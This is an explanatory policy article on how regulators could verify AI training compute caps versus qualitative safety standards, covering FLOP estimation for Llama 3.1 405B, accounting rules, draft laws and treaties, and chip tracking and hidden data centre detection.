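# Verifying AI compute caps compared with verifying qualitative safety standards

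## What a compute cap and a safety standard each require

Governments that want to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can cap a quantity that goes into building a model, usually the amount of computation used to train it. They can also set a standard for the result, such as a duty to keep the model's risks at an acceptable level. Neither rule does much unless someone outside the company can tell whether it is complying. Verification means gathering the evidence for that judgement, and caps and standards require quite different evidence.

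Suppose a developer may not use more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP) to train a model and may not release a model that poses unacceptable risk. It plans to run 20,000 AI chips for three months.

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for neural network arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. That arithmetic is mostly multiplying and adding numbers with fractional parts, and each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Training compute is the total number of FLOP a developer uses to produce a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares training compute to the distance a car travels. In that comparison, FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed.

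With these units, the developer can work out before training starts whether a planned run would comply with the compute rule. An H100 has a rated speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so 20,000 of them perform about 2 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 after some 58 days. Real runs are slower because chips wait for data and for one another, but at full speed a three-month run would break the rule, and the developer would have to shorten it or use fewer chips. The developer can't do a similar calculation for the risk rule, because nobody knows quite what the model will be able to do until it exists, and even then somebody has to decide which risks are unacceptable.

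A compute cap is an amount of compute that a developer may not exceed. A compute threshold is also stated as an amount of compute, but a developer may lawfully cross it and then takes on extra duties. A compute allocation cap limits the share of a company's compute that may go to a given use, such as making models more capable. A qualitative safety standard requires an outcome or quality, such as acceptable risk or adequate safeguards, and someone must judge whether the developer meets it.

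### Five steps in checking a rule

To check compliance with any rule, a verifier has to define what the rule covers, obtain evidence, compare the evidence with the rule, reach a finding, and act on it.

A compute cap has to define which operations count. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommend counting only pre-training, the large first run that gives a model its general knowledge, while European law also counts later stages. The evidence must then show how many chips ran, how fast and for how long. Checking compliance means comparing two numbers, so the finding is yes or no, within measurement error. The authority can then halt the run or impose a penalty.

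A safety standard needs judgement at nearly every step, and even a definition with numbers in it leaves room for dispute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on the most advanced ("frontier") models, both define a "catastrophic risk" by the deaths, injuries or property damage that could follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared them with a federal draft of June 2026 and found that the state laws count only harm from a "single incident", whereas the federal draft had no such limit. A model that contributed to many small disasters might therefore meet the federal definition but not the state one.

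The evidence for a safety standard comes largely from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and from the developer's account of its safeguards. This evidence is hard to compare with the standard because the two have no common unit. For example, a test might show that a model halves the time a biology student needs to complete a laboratory procedure. Whether this makes the risk of a man-made epidemic unacceptable depends on how many people would attempt one, what other help they could find, and how much danger the public ought to bear. Two competent examiners could therefore agree on the test result but disagree on whether the model meets the standard.

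A cap still requires that kind of judgement. Somebody had to decide that 10^26 FLOP was too much, and that decision rests on guesses about danger much like the examiners' guesses. But legislators or treaty negotiators set a cap once, for every developer, while an official applying a standard has to make the judgement again for each model, with that model's developer in the room.

Judging risk case by case has advantages. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, considers a regime that limits each company by the level of risk it creates. Companies would have reason to agree on training methods that were ten times less efficient but safer, because the change would lower every company's measured risk. They could also push capabilities forward when they had a strong case that doing so was safe. A plain compute cap rewards neither, and a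 developer that switched to the less efficient method would get a weaker model from the same allowance. The AI Futures Project calls a well-run version of the risk-based regime ideal, but warns that risk assessment is subjective, which leaves the regime more exposed to a malicious or incompetent government. The central trade-off for verification is that a rule that tracks danger more closely also gives more discretion to whoever applies it.

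*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives several practical reasons to regulate compute. No developer can train a model without it, developers can estimate it before training, and outsiders can verify it afterwards. Training the most advanced models also costs millions of dollars and usually needs specialised hardware, so a high enough threshold exempts universities and small companies. But the article recommends using the threshold only as a filter for deciding where regulators should look more closely, because compute does not track every risk and better algorithms keep reducing the amount that a given capability requires. Legislators have so far followed that advice.

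### Thresholds in law

The best-known compute threshold in force is in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024. Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that could spread widely through the EU because of a model's capabilities or reach. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in this category on other grounds.

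The developer of a model in the category must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure against theft and attack. These duties are mostly qualitative. The 10^25 FLOP threshold determines which models they apply to, but it is not a cap, and nothing in the Act forbids training a model at 10^26 FLOP or at 10^28. An EU official who checks compliance counts operations to learn whether the duties apply, and must then judge whether the developer has assessed its risks properly.

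American law has used a higher figure for the same purpose. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked the order. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, but the state later enacted SB 53, which uses 10^26 operations to define the "frontier developers" it covers and adds a revenue test to single out the large ones. No law in force in the European Union or the United States caps training compute.

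Growth in compute affects a threshold and a cap differently. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, a rate that takes it from 10^25 to 10^26 in around twenty months. A fixed threshold covers more models as they grow, which gives the regulator more files to read, whereas a fixed cap would stop the growth itself, or at least the part that comes from using more compute.

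### The caps in a draft agreement

Specific cap levels are found only in proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published the full text of a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, and they want to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until people know how to do so safely. The United States and China would lead the treaty's coalition.

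Their draft prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP. They call this limit the Strict Threshold, though it is a cap by the definitions above. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would need approval, and the coalition's authorities would monitor the run. Below 10^22 FLOP, a developer could train freely. People could keep using existing AI models of any size.

The cap of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the figure that only triggers duties in Europe. Scher and colleagues estimate that two near-frontier models of 2025 exceeded it, with training compute of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The treaty would therefore prohibit anyone from training models like these again. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap mainly because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, and setting the cap too high could be catastrophic.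 They also expect models trained at 10^24 FLOP to become more capable, potentially much more, as algorithms and data improve, and they would let the parties change the numbers after the agreement takes effect.

To make the cap checkable, the draft also limits where chips may be. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility; 16 of these chips cost around $500,000 in 2025. At the rated speed used above, such a cluster would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, but only about a week to perform 10^22. The chip limit therefore helps enforce the prohibition much more than it helps enforce the requirement to seek approval. A small group with a legal, unmonitored cluster could pass the lower threshold within days, and inspectors would have to find out some other way.

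Even this draft, the most numerical of the proposals, includes a qualitative rule. Developers could get around a compute cap by finding better algorithms, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that advances toward superintelligence or undermines the treaty's verification. Such research can't be counted, so inspectors would look for it through interviews and whistleblowers, and someone would have to decide whether a given paper or experiment is restricted. A government that adopted the treaty would take on both the cap and this rule, and the rule might well be harder to police. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

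A bill from US Senator Bernie Sanders pursues the same goal without a proxy. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The ban depends on what a system can do, so a regulator would need to use tests to recognise superintelligence or the approach to it. The clearest evidence of a violation would come only when superintelligence already existed. A cap on training compute can stop a project long before that point, but it also stops projects that would have done no harm. Senators in both parties expected neither Sanders's bill nor two others before Congress that month to advance, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*.

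### The three American bills of late 2026

Three further proposals have since become the main candidates for federal law: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None has passed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, found that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, give the government power to block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in force. The bills differ in the kind of rule developers would have to follow.

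The FRONTIER Act is mainly a disclosure bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's name on the new version. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version covers developers that use at least 10^26 operations of training compute, and their heavier duties depend on their revenue and spending on AI. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, the main duties are to publish a report on each new model's capabilities, intended uses and risk assessments, and to tell the government about critical safety incidents. Developers would face civil penalties for violations. The government would license independent verification organisations, private bodies that check developers' compliance.

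A regulator can easily tell whether a company has published a report, but deciding whether the risk assessment inside it is sound takes judgement. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' text of *The FRONTIER Act* defines catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and uses the phrase "acceptable levels" for how well developers mitigate it. Those numbers cover only the size of a disaster, so whoever reads the assessment has to decide how likely a disaster can be before the risk is unacceptable. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards.

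Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service lists as introduced on December 3, would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model and independent verification organisations do the checking. Licensing changes the order of events more than it changes the standard. Under a disclosure law, a model stays on the market until the regulator finds a fault and acts, whereas a licensing system makes the developer wait for a finding in its favour, so doubt about the evidence counts against release.

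The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. Jacobs's office presented the plan in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed on December 2. The draft would place government examiners, called embedded evaluators, inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. These provisions combine a qualitative standard with close supervision.

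The draft also contains a clause that appears to permit a compute cap. As Hashim and colleagues quote it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to keep within bounds on either "the rate of growth in capabilities" or the inputs they use to build frontier models. Compute is the most obvious input, so the bound could be a compute cap or a compute allocation cap, which limits the share that goes to building stronger models. The clause sets no figure. It has companies "specify" the bounds as well as keep to them, which suggests that a developer might propose its own number and CAISI might then have to decide whether that number was low enough.

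The clause's bound on capability growth has the form of a cap, with a rate that the company must stay under, but no instrument measures capability as directly as a log of chip-hours gives FLOP. An examiner would have to choose the tests, score successive models on them and decide what counts as a year's growth, and a company could dispute each choice. Verifying this bound would therefore be like verifying a safety standard, even though the statute would state it as a number. A bound on compute would be simpler to verify, since CAISI would only need to determine how many operations the company had used. Either bound would probably come late, because most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary, however, would gain the power to issue emergency halting orders almost at once.

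## Measuring the compute of a declared training run

To enforce a compute cap, a regulator has to find out how many operations a declared training run took. Developers estimate this number in two standard ways, from the chips used and how long they ran or from the size of the model and its training data. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in July 2024, is a useful test case because Meta published the inputs for both.

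### Estimating from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the average share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. Meta reports the number of chips multiplied by the training time as 30.84 million H100-hours, or 1.11 × 10^11 H100-seconds. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper, the run used up to about 16,000 chips, which would take about 78 days to accumulate those hours.

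Using a chip's headline peak speed can double a compute estimate. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format that Meta used, and marks the figure with an asterisk. Nvidia (2024) explains in a footnote to an earlier data sheet that starred figures assume sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips weights that are zero, and that the speed is half as high without it. Meta's utilisation figures imply the lower speed of 989 trillion, which the European Commission (2025) also uses for the H100 in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

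At 989 trillion operations a second each, the chips could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations in the declared hours. They performed far fewer, partly because large clusters break down. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day period. It reported utilisation of 38% to 43% while training was under way, and useful training for more than 90% of the elapsed time. Multiplying 41%, for the 16,384-chip set-up, by 90% gives an overall utilisation of about 37% and a total of 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. An overall utilisation of 35% would give 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

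### Estimating from the model and its data

The parameter method needs no information about chips. For a dense language model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or word fragments it reads. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure Meta reports.

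The 6 comes from the two halves of a training step. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the training software calculates one set of corrections for each layer's parameters and another to pass back to the previous layer. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that each set takes roughly as much compute as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds about four operations per parameter to the forward pass's two.

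The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to one another. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, also left it out because it typically took less than 10% of the total. For Llama, *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, about 7% more than the simple formula. Nvidia puts one 8,192-token training sequence for this model at 2.17 × 10^16 operations, which scales up to 4.1 × 10^25 for the whole data set. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer, so a developer that trained mainly on very long documents would need the detailed count.

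Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, and developers count only these active parameters when calculating compute. *UberWeb* (2026) does this to compare the compute used for several open models. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token therefore counts as a 50-billion-parameter model. A regulator who knew only its full size would overestimate the compute twentyfold.

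### How far the estimates can differ

The close match for Llama is weaker confirmation than it looks. Developers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations needed per token, then dividing by the chips' peak speed, as in Nvidia's benchmarking instructions. The operations per token come from the parameter method, so when a developer puts this utilisation into the hardware formula, the chips, hours and peak speed cancel out and the result is the parameter estimate again. The hardware method is an independent check only if the utilisation comes from somewhere else, such as the usual range for similar runs, which Erben and colleagues put at 20% to 60%. For Meta's chip-hours, that range gives 2.2 × 10^25 to 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

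Across 23 models for which both estimates exist, Erben and colleagues found that the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They also cite earlier work by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, which found that the methods differ by at most a factor of 2.

One of the European Commission's own examples suggests that the gap can be wider. For an unnamed language model with a billion parameters and 370,000 H100-hours of training, the Commission assumes 50% utilisation and calculates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the parameter formula, that total would require about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as in the largest data set among the Commission's other examples. *UberWeb* puts Llama-3.2-1B, a model of the same size, at 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, a twelfth of the Commission's figure. Such a gap could arise if, for example, a developer ran a larger model to teach the small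 one, because the chip-hours would include that work and the formula would not.

### The Joint Research Centre's checks

Erben and colleagues propose that every developer report both estimates and the information behind them: the number and type of chips, the hours, the utilisation, the model's design and the amount of data. The developer would file a first notice once it had committed its chips, usually three or four weeks before training, and add detail when training ended. A regulator could then compare the two estimates with each other and check the planned training run against the completed one.

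A more than tenfold gap between the estimates would be evidence of non-compliance. For smaller gaps, the regulator could ask the developer to justify each input. The European Commission chose a looser rule that lets developers use either method if, in their own best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%. They must document their assumptions.

These margins matter little for a threshold. Llama 3.1 405B is so far above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP that halving the estimate would not change its status. A cap gives developers a reason to train right up to the limit, and there the margins can decide the finding. Suppose the cap is 10^26 FLOP:

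- A developer declares 8 × 10^25. With a 30% error, the true figure could be 1.04 × 10^26, which breaks the cap.
- The parameter method gives 6 × 10^25 and the hardware method gives 1.2 × 10^26. The gap is a factor of 2, so honest estimates could differ this much, and they point to opposite findings.
- The parameter method gives 3.2 × 10^25 and the hardware method gives 3.1 × 10^26. The gap is just under 10, so it does not count as evidence of non-compliance, although the hardware figure is three times the cap.

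Erben and colleagues would settle such cases by averaging the estimates. The main text of their study uses the geometric mean, which puts the last developer just under 10^26, barely compliant. Their annex uses the harmonic mean, which gives 5.8 × 10^25. The two means are similar when the estimates are close, but here the harmonic mean makes a marginal case look comfortably compliant. A stricter regulator could require the higher estimate to be under the cap. If the estimates can differ by a factor of 2 even when a developer reports honestly, a cautious developer would then plan to use about half the compute it is allowed.

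Comparing the two estimates does not catch a developer that understates its tokens and its hardware hours by the same factor. Suppose a developer trains a model of Llama's size on 46.8 trillion tokens using 92.5 million H100-hours, both three times Meta's figures. The run takes about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If the developer declares a third of the tokens and a third of the hours, both methods give about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. They agree as closely as they do on Meta's published figures, so the declaration passes. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot detect fraudulent reporting, and that direct verification would require the authority or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware.

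Energy data can partly solve this problem, because a regulator can estimate chip-hours from electricity use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server, and by 1.14 for cooling and other overheads in a typical AI data centre. At full power, each H100-hour takes about 1.45 kilowatt-hours, so Meta's 30.84 million hours would take about 45 gigawatt-hours. The developer in the fraud example would have used roughly three times as much electricity as its declaration implied. But chips do not always run at full power, and other work may share the building, so the method would detect a threefold understatement more easily than a 20% one. It also works only if the electricity figures come from someone other than the developer.

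Cloud providers can supply this kind of evidence because they rent out the chips for many training runs and already keep records for billing and performance monitoring. A regulator could learn from these records how many chips a customer used, for how long, and how closely the chips were connected. Multiplying the chip-hours by the chips' peak speed gives only an upper limit on the compute used. For Llama, that limit would be 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which would wrongly suggest that the run breached a 10^26 cap when it used less than half that much.

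Erben and colleagues also point to legal obstacles, since about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest that developers could volunteer the records as proof of compliance. The records are much less useful when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company. Meta trained Llama 3 on its own clusters, so a regulator would have had no separate provider to ask. A developer could also split a run between several providers.

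A regulator can also compare a model's test scores with the scores expected from its declared compute. Unexpectedly high scores would justify an investigation, but the developer could attribute them to better data or algorithms, and the regulator would have to judge whether that was plausible. An employee who knew the true figures could settle the question faster, so Erben and colleagues also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers.

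### What counts as training

The estimates above also depend on which operations count as part of the run. This mattered little for the 2024 Llama run, where Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, in which Meta trained the finished base model on example answers, took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. For the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, they estimate that about 20% of the compute was spent after pre-training.

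The AI Act counts compute for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The Commission applies this broadly, with a list of exceptions. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower test that counts a computation if it updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, 2025) would count nearly all the compute a developer uses on the project, because developers could move compute into any exempt activity.

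| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (training on the model's own scored attempts) | Count the updates and the attempts, but not the training of a separate scoring model | Count the updates and the attempts | Count all of it |
| Synthetic data (training text that a model writes) | Count writing it, including rejected samples, unless the data are public | Leave out writing it if other models could reuse it | Count writing it, except for free, open data from others |
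| Distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) | Leave out the teacher's own training | Count running the teacher, but not training it | Count training the teacher too |
| Discarded runs | Leave out experiments that yield only lessons for staff | Leave out | Count |
| Merged models | Count the training of all the merged weights | Count a shared base once, plus each model's further training | Count everything the project spent |

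The Commission's rule can give a total more than four times larger than Erben and colleagues' rule for the same work. Suppose a developer has a model write 100 samples, keeps the best 10 and trains a model of the same size on them once. Writing takes about 2 operations per parameter per token and training takes 6. The Commission would count 200 units for writing and 60 for training, while Erben and colleagues would count only the 60 if the samples were reusable.

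Reinforcement learning can use far more compute to generate training data than to update the model's parameters. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues report that it took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only 10^11 to train on it. A rule that covered only the parameter updates would miss more than 99% of the compute, so they count the self-play as well.

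The compute counted for a model assembled from existing ones can vary by a factor of 10, depending on the rule used. Erben and colleagues consider ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, combined into one mixture-of-experts model. They recommend counting only the largest model's compute, which gives a total of 10^25 FLOP, while the Commission's rule for integrating existing weights would give 10^26. They concede that a developer could hide compute by combining models, but they had seen no sign that this would become common.

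Low-precision arithmetic raises a similar problem. The Commission and Erben and colleagues both count every operation equally, whatever its number format. But Erben and colleagues suggest that for models with one-bit weights, the 6 in the formula might fall as low as 0.16, a figure they derive from energy use. With 0.16 in place of 6, a run with Llama's parameters and tokens would come to about 10^24 FLOP, the cap in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

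### Limiting what developers can leave out

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* leaving recomputation out of the count, arguing that when chips repeat calculations to save memory, they add nothing to the model's capability. It would also leave out discarded branches. Casper and colleagues object that guidelines of this kind would let developers omit substantial parts of their work. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs under $6 million, a figure that excluded the cost of training the stronger model used to help train it.

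Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together take less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asks for it. A developer could then exceed a cap of 10^26 FLOP by reporting 9.9 × 10^25 and leaving out another 2.4 × 10^25.

Exemptions for public material can also be abused. The Commission excludes the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can access, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. A developer could therefore avoid counting this compute by publishing its own synthetic data before training on it. Casper and colleagues also exempt free, open resources, but suggest that regulators count anything the same developer released within, for example, the previous six months.

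Developers could also divide the work between companies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If a regime with a cap copied that rule, one company could train to 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another could add 2.9 × 10^25 without having to report it. Casper and colleagues would close part of this gap by treating formal partners as a single developer.

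They would also require an itemised report that auditors can check, with a reason for each estimate and exemption, and would set a separate limit on spending. A developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know how much compute was used to produce them, but it has an invoice showing what it paid.

Casper and colleagues make one exception that requires the same kind of judgement as a safety standard. They would exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that a compute cap does not discourage safety work. The developer would have to show that the work did not also make the model more capable. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions, because safety and capability training are often hard to tell apart and safety techniques can themselves improve a model.

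## Finding chips and training runs that nobody declared

Checking a declared training run does not reveal an undeclared one. A company could file an accurate report on one model and train another on chips that the regulator doesn't know about. To enforce a compute cap, a regulator therefore needs an inventory of AI chips, with their owners and locations, that is complete enough that nobody could break the cap with unlisted chips.

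*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides this work into three problems: stopping monitored chips from being used to break the rules, tracking new chips into monitored facilities, and detecting hidden capacity, meaning existing chips that nobody monitors. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements, which mostly concentrate on chips already monitored. They conclude that detecting hidden capacity will fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, because inspectors would have to find ever smaller facilities that they don't know exist.

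### Counting chips along the supply chain

A regulator could count AI chips most easily at the factories, because very few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. It prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of fast memory chips placed beside them. Finally, TSMC joins the processor and memory into one unit, a step called advanced packaging.

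In an interview with Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described the route chips take after packaging. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but manufacturers outside the United States produce them. A chip may go through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling.

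| Stage | Main companies | What a regulator could count |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Machines delivered, to learn which factories could make advanced chips |
| Fabrication | TSMC; SMIC for China's Huawei | Wafers and working processors |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Memory stacks shipped |
| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | Finished chips, by serial number |
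| Server assembly | Dell, Super Micro and others | Chips in each server |
| Sale | Distributors and resellers | Every change of owner |
| Installation | Data centre operators | Chips on site, compared with the sales record |

Inspectors could check records from the early stages of chip production against one another. Each model of AI chip uses a fixed number of memory stacks, so inspectors could calculate how many chips a delivery of memory should yield, allowing for faulty units, and compare that with the packaging plant's declared output. A plant that hid finished chips would also need a memory maker to falsify its records.

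Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could already track new chips. Under their regime, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a monitored facility, governments would by default refuse transfers to anywhere else, and a factory that could not be tracked would have to stop production. A secret factory for frontier chips is not feasible today because the work is too complex and needs too large a plant.

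The regime would need China's participation because Huawei's AI chips come increasingly from SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, and inspectors who counted chips only at TSMC would miss them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* traced Huawei's 2024 and 2025 output to a stock of processors that TSMC had already made, and forecast that SMIC would soon have enough capacity to replace that stock. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

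There is no public count of the world's AI chips yet. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's stock was more than 15 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is enough hardware to match the speed of one H100 chip. Epoch AI relied on financial reports and analysts' estimates because companies often don't disclose exact sales, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

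### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would have to update it whenever they sold or moved a chip. Inspectors could use it to discover that a site holds fewer chips than it should, but they couldn't tell a false entry from a true one without visiting. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that American export officials had no reliable way to know where chips ended up after their first export.

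Ping-based location verification could replace many of the visits. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,000 kilometres away. Slow networks can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. A fast reply therefore shows that the chip is in the permitted region, provided that nobody has copied its identity, while a slow reply or silence only gives investigators a reason to look. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that a software-only version looks feasible and fairly cheap, and recommends combining it with a central registry.

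Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues reviewed five ways to check a chip's location: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning and pings. Only physical inspections and pings met all four of their criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In the more than 10 million scenarios they simulated, physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Feldgoise still wants inspections to follow up leads, and says that pings have serious limitations.

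The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would make such checks compulsory for exported chips. In November 2026, legislators were considering adding it to the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him they could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

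The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department accept "periodic" audits instead of pings. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner could move chips before a scheduled audit. Rehman argues that inspections should come at random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections do.

A cap would need wider coverage than the bill offers. The version Rehman quotes applies to chips that companies export to a foreign country or transfer within one. A regulator enforcing a cap on American developers would learn nothing from it about chips that stay in the United States, which has more large AI data centres than any other country.

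### Customers who rent chips

Developers can also rent chips, so a regulator may need to know who a cloud provider's customers are as well as what hardware it has. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud provider confirms the notification before granting access to large amounts of compute. This check would reveal an undeclared run by a customer who rents openly and in bulk. Like cloud billing records, it would miss a company that trains on its own chips. The Board also warns that a developer could rent in another jurisdiction.

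American export rules had a similar gap, because they mainly concerned where chips went, not who used them. In November 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule that requires a licence for certain advanced hardware if the exporter knows it will give significant computing access to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under the strictest controls, which include China. The rule also considers where a customer's ultimate parent company is based. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), it adds licence requirements for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The remote access requirement applies only if the exporter knows about the access, so a customer that conceals its ownership could still evade it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that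 without some form of customer identification, the US government cannot know how China uses the compute it can access.

### Looking for hidden buildings

When records don't reveal a data centre, investigators can look for the site. Koopmanschap and Barten compared facilities of different sizes and found that the visible signs diminish quickly as a site gets smaller. The table adds the time each site would need to reach two possible caps if its chips averaged 37% of peak speed, the rate Meta's figures imply for Llama 3.1.

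| H100s on site | Power | What an outsider could see | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large cooling plant | 8 hours | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on many hospitals and supermarkets | 1 month | 9 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 87 years |

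Satellite images are useful mainly for finding data centres above 10 megawatts (MW). A data centre of that size needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, and a row of cooling towers beside such a small building is unusual. Joshua Clymer's automated classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW limit rests on this one study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. Aircraft can take sharper pictures, but they need permission to fly over, and a data centre in an ordinary-looking building is still hard to identify.

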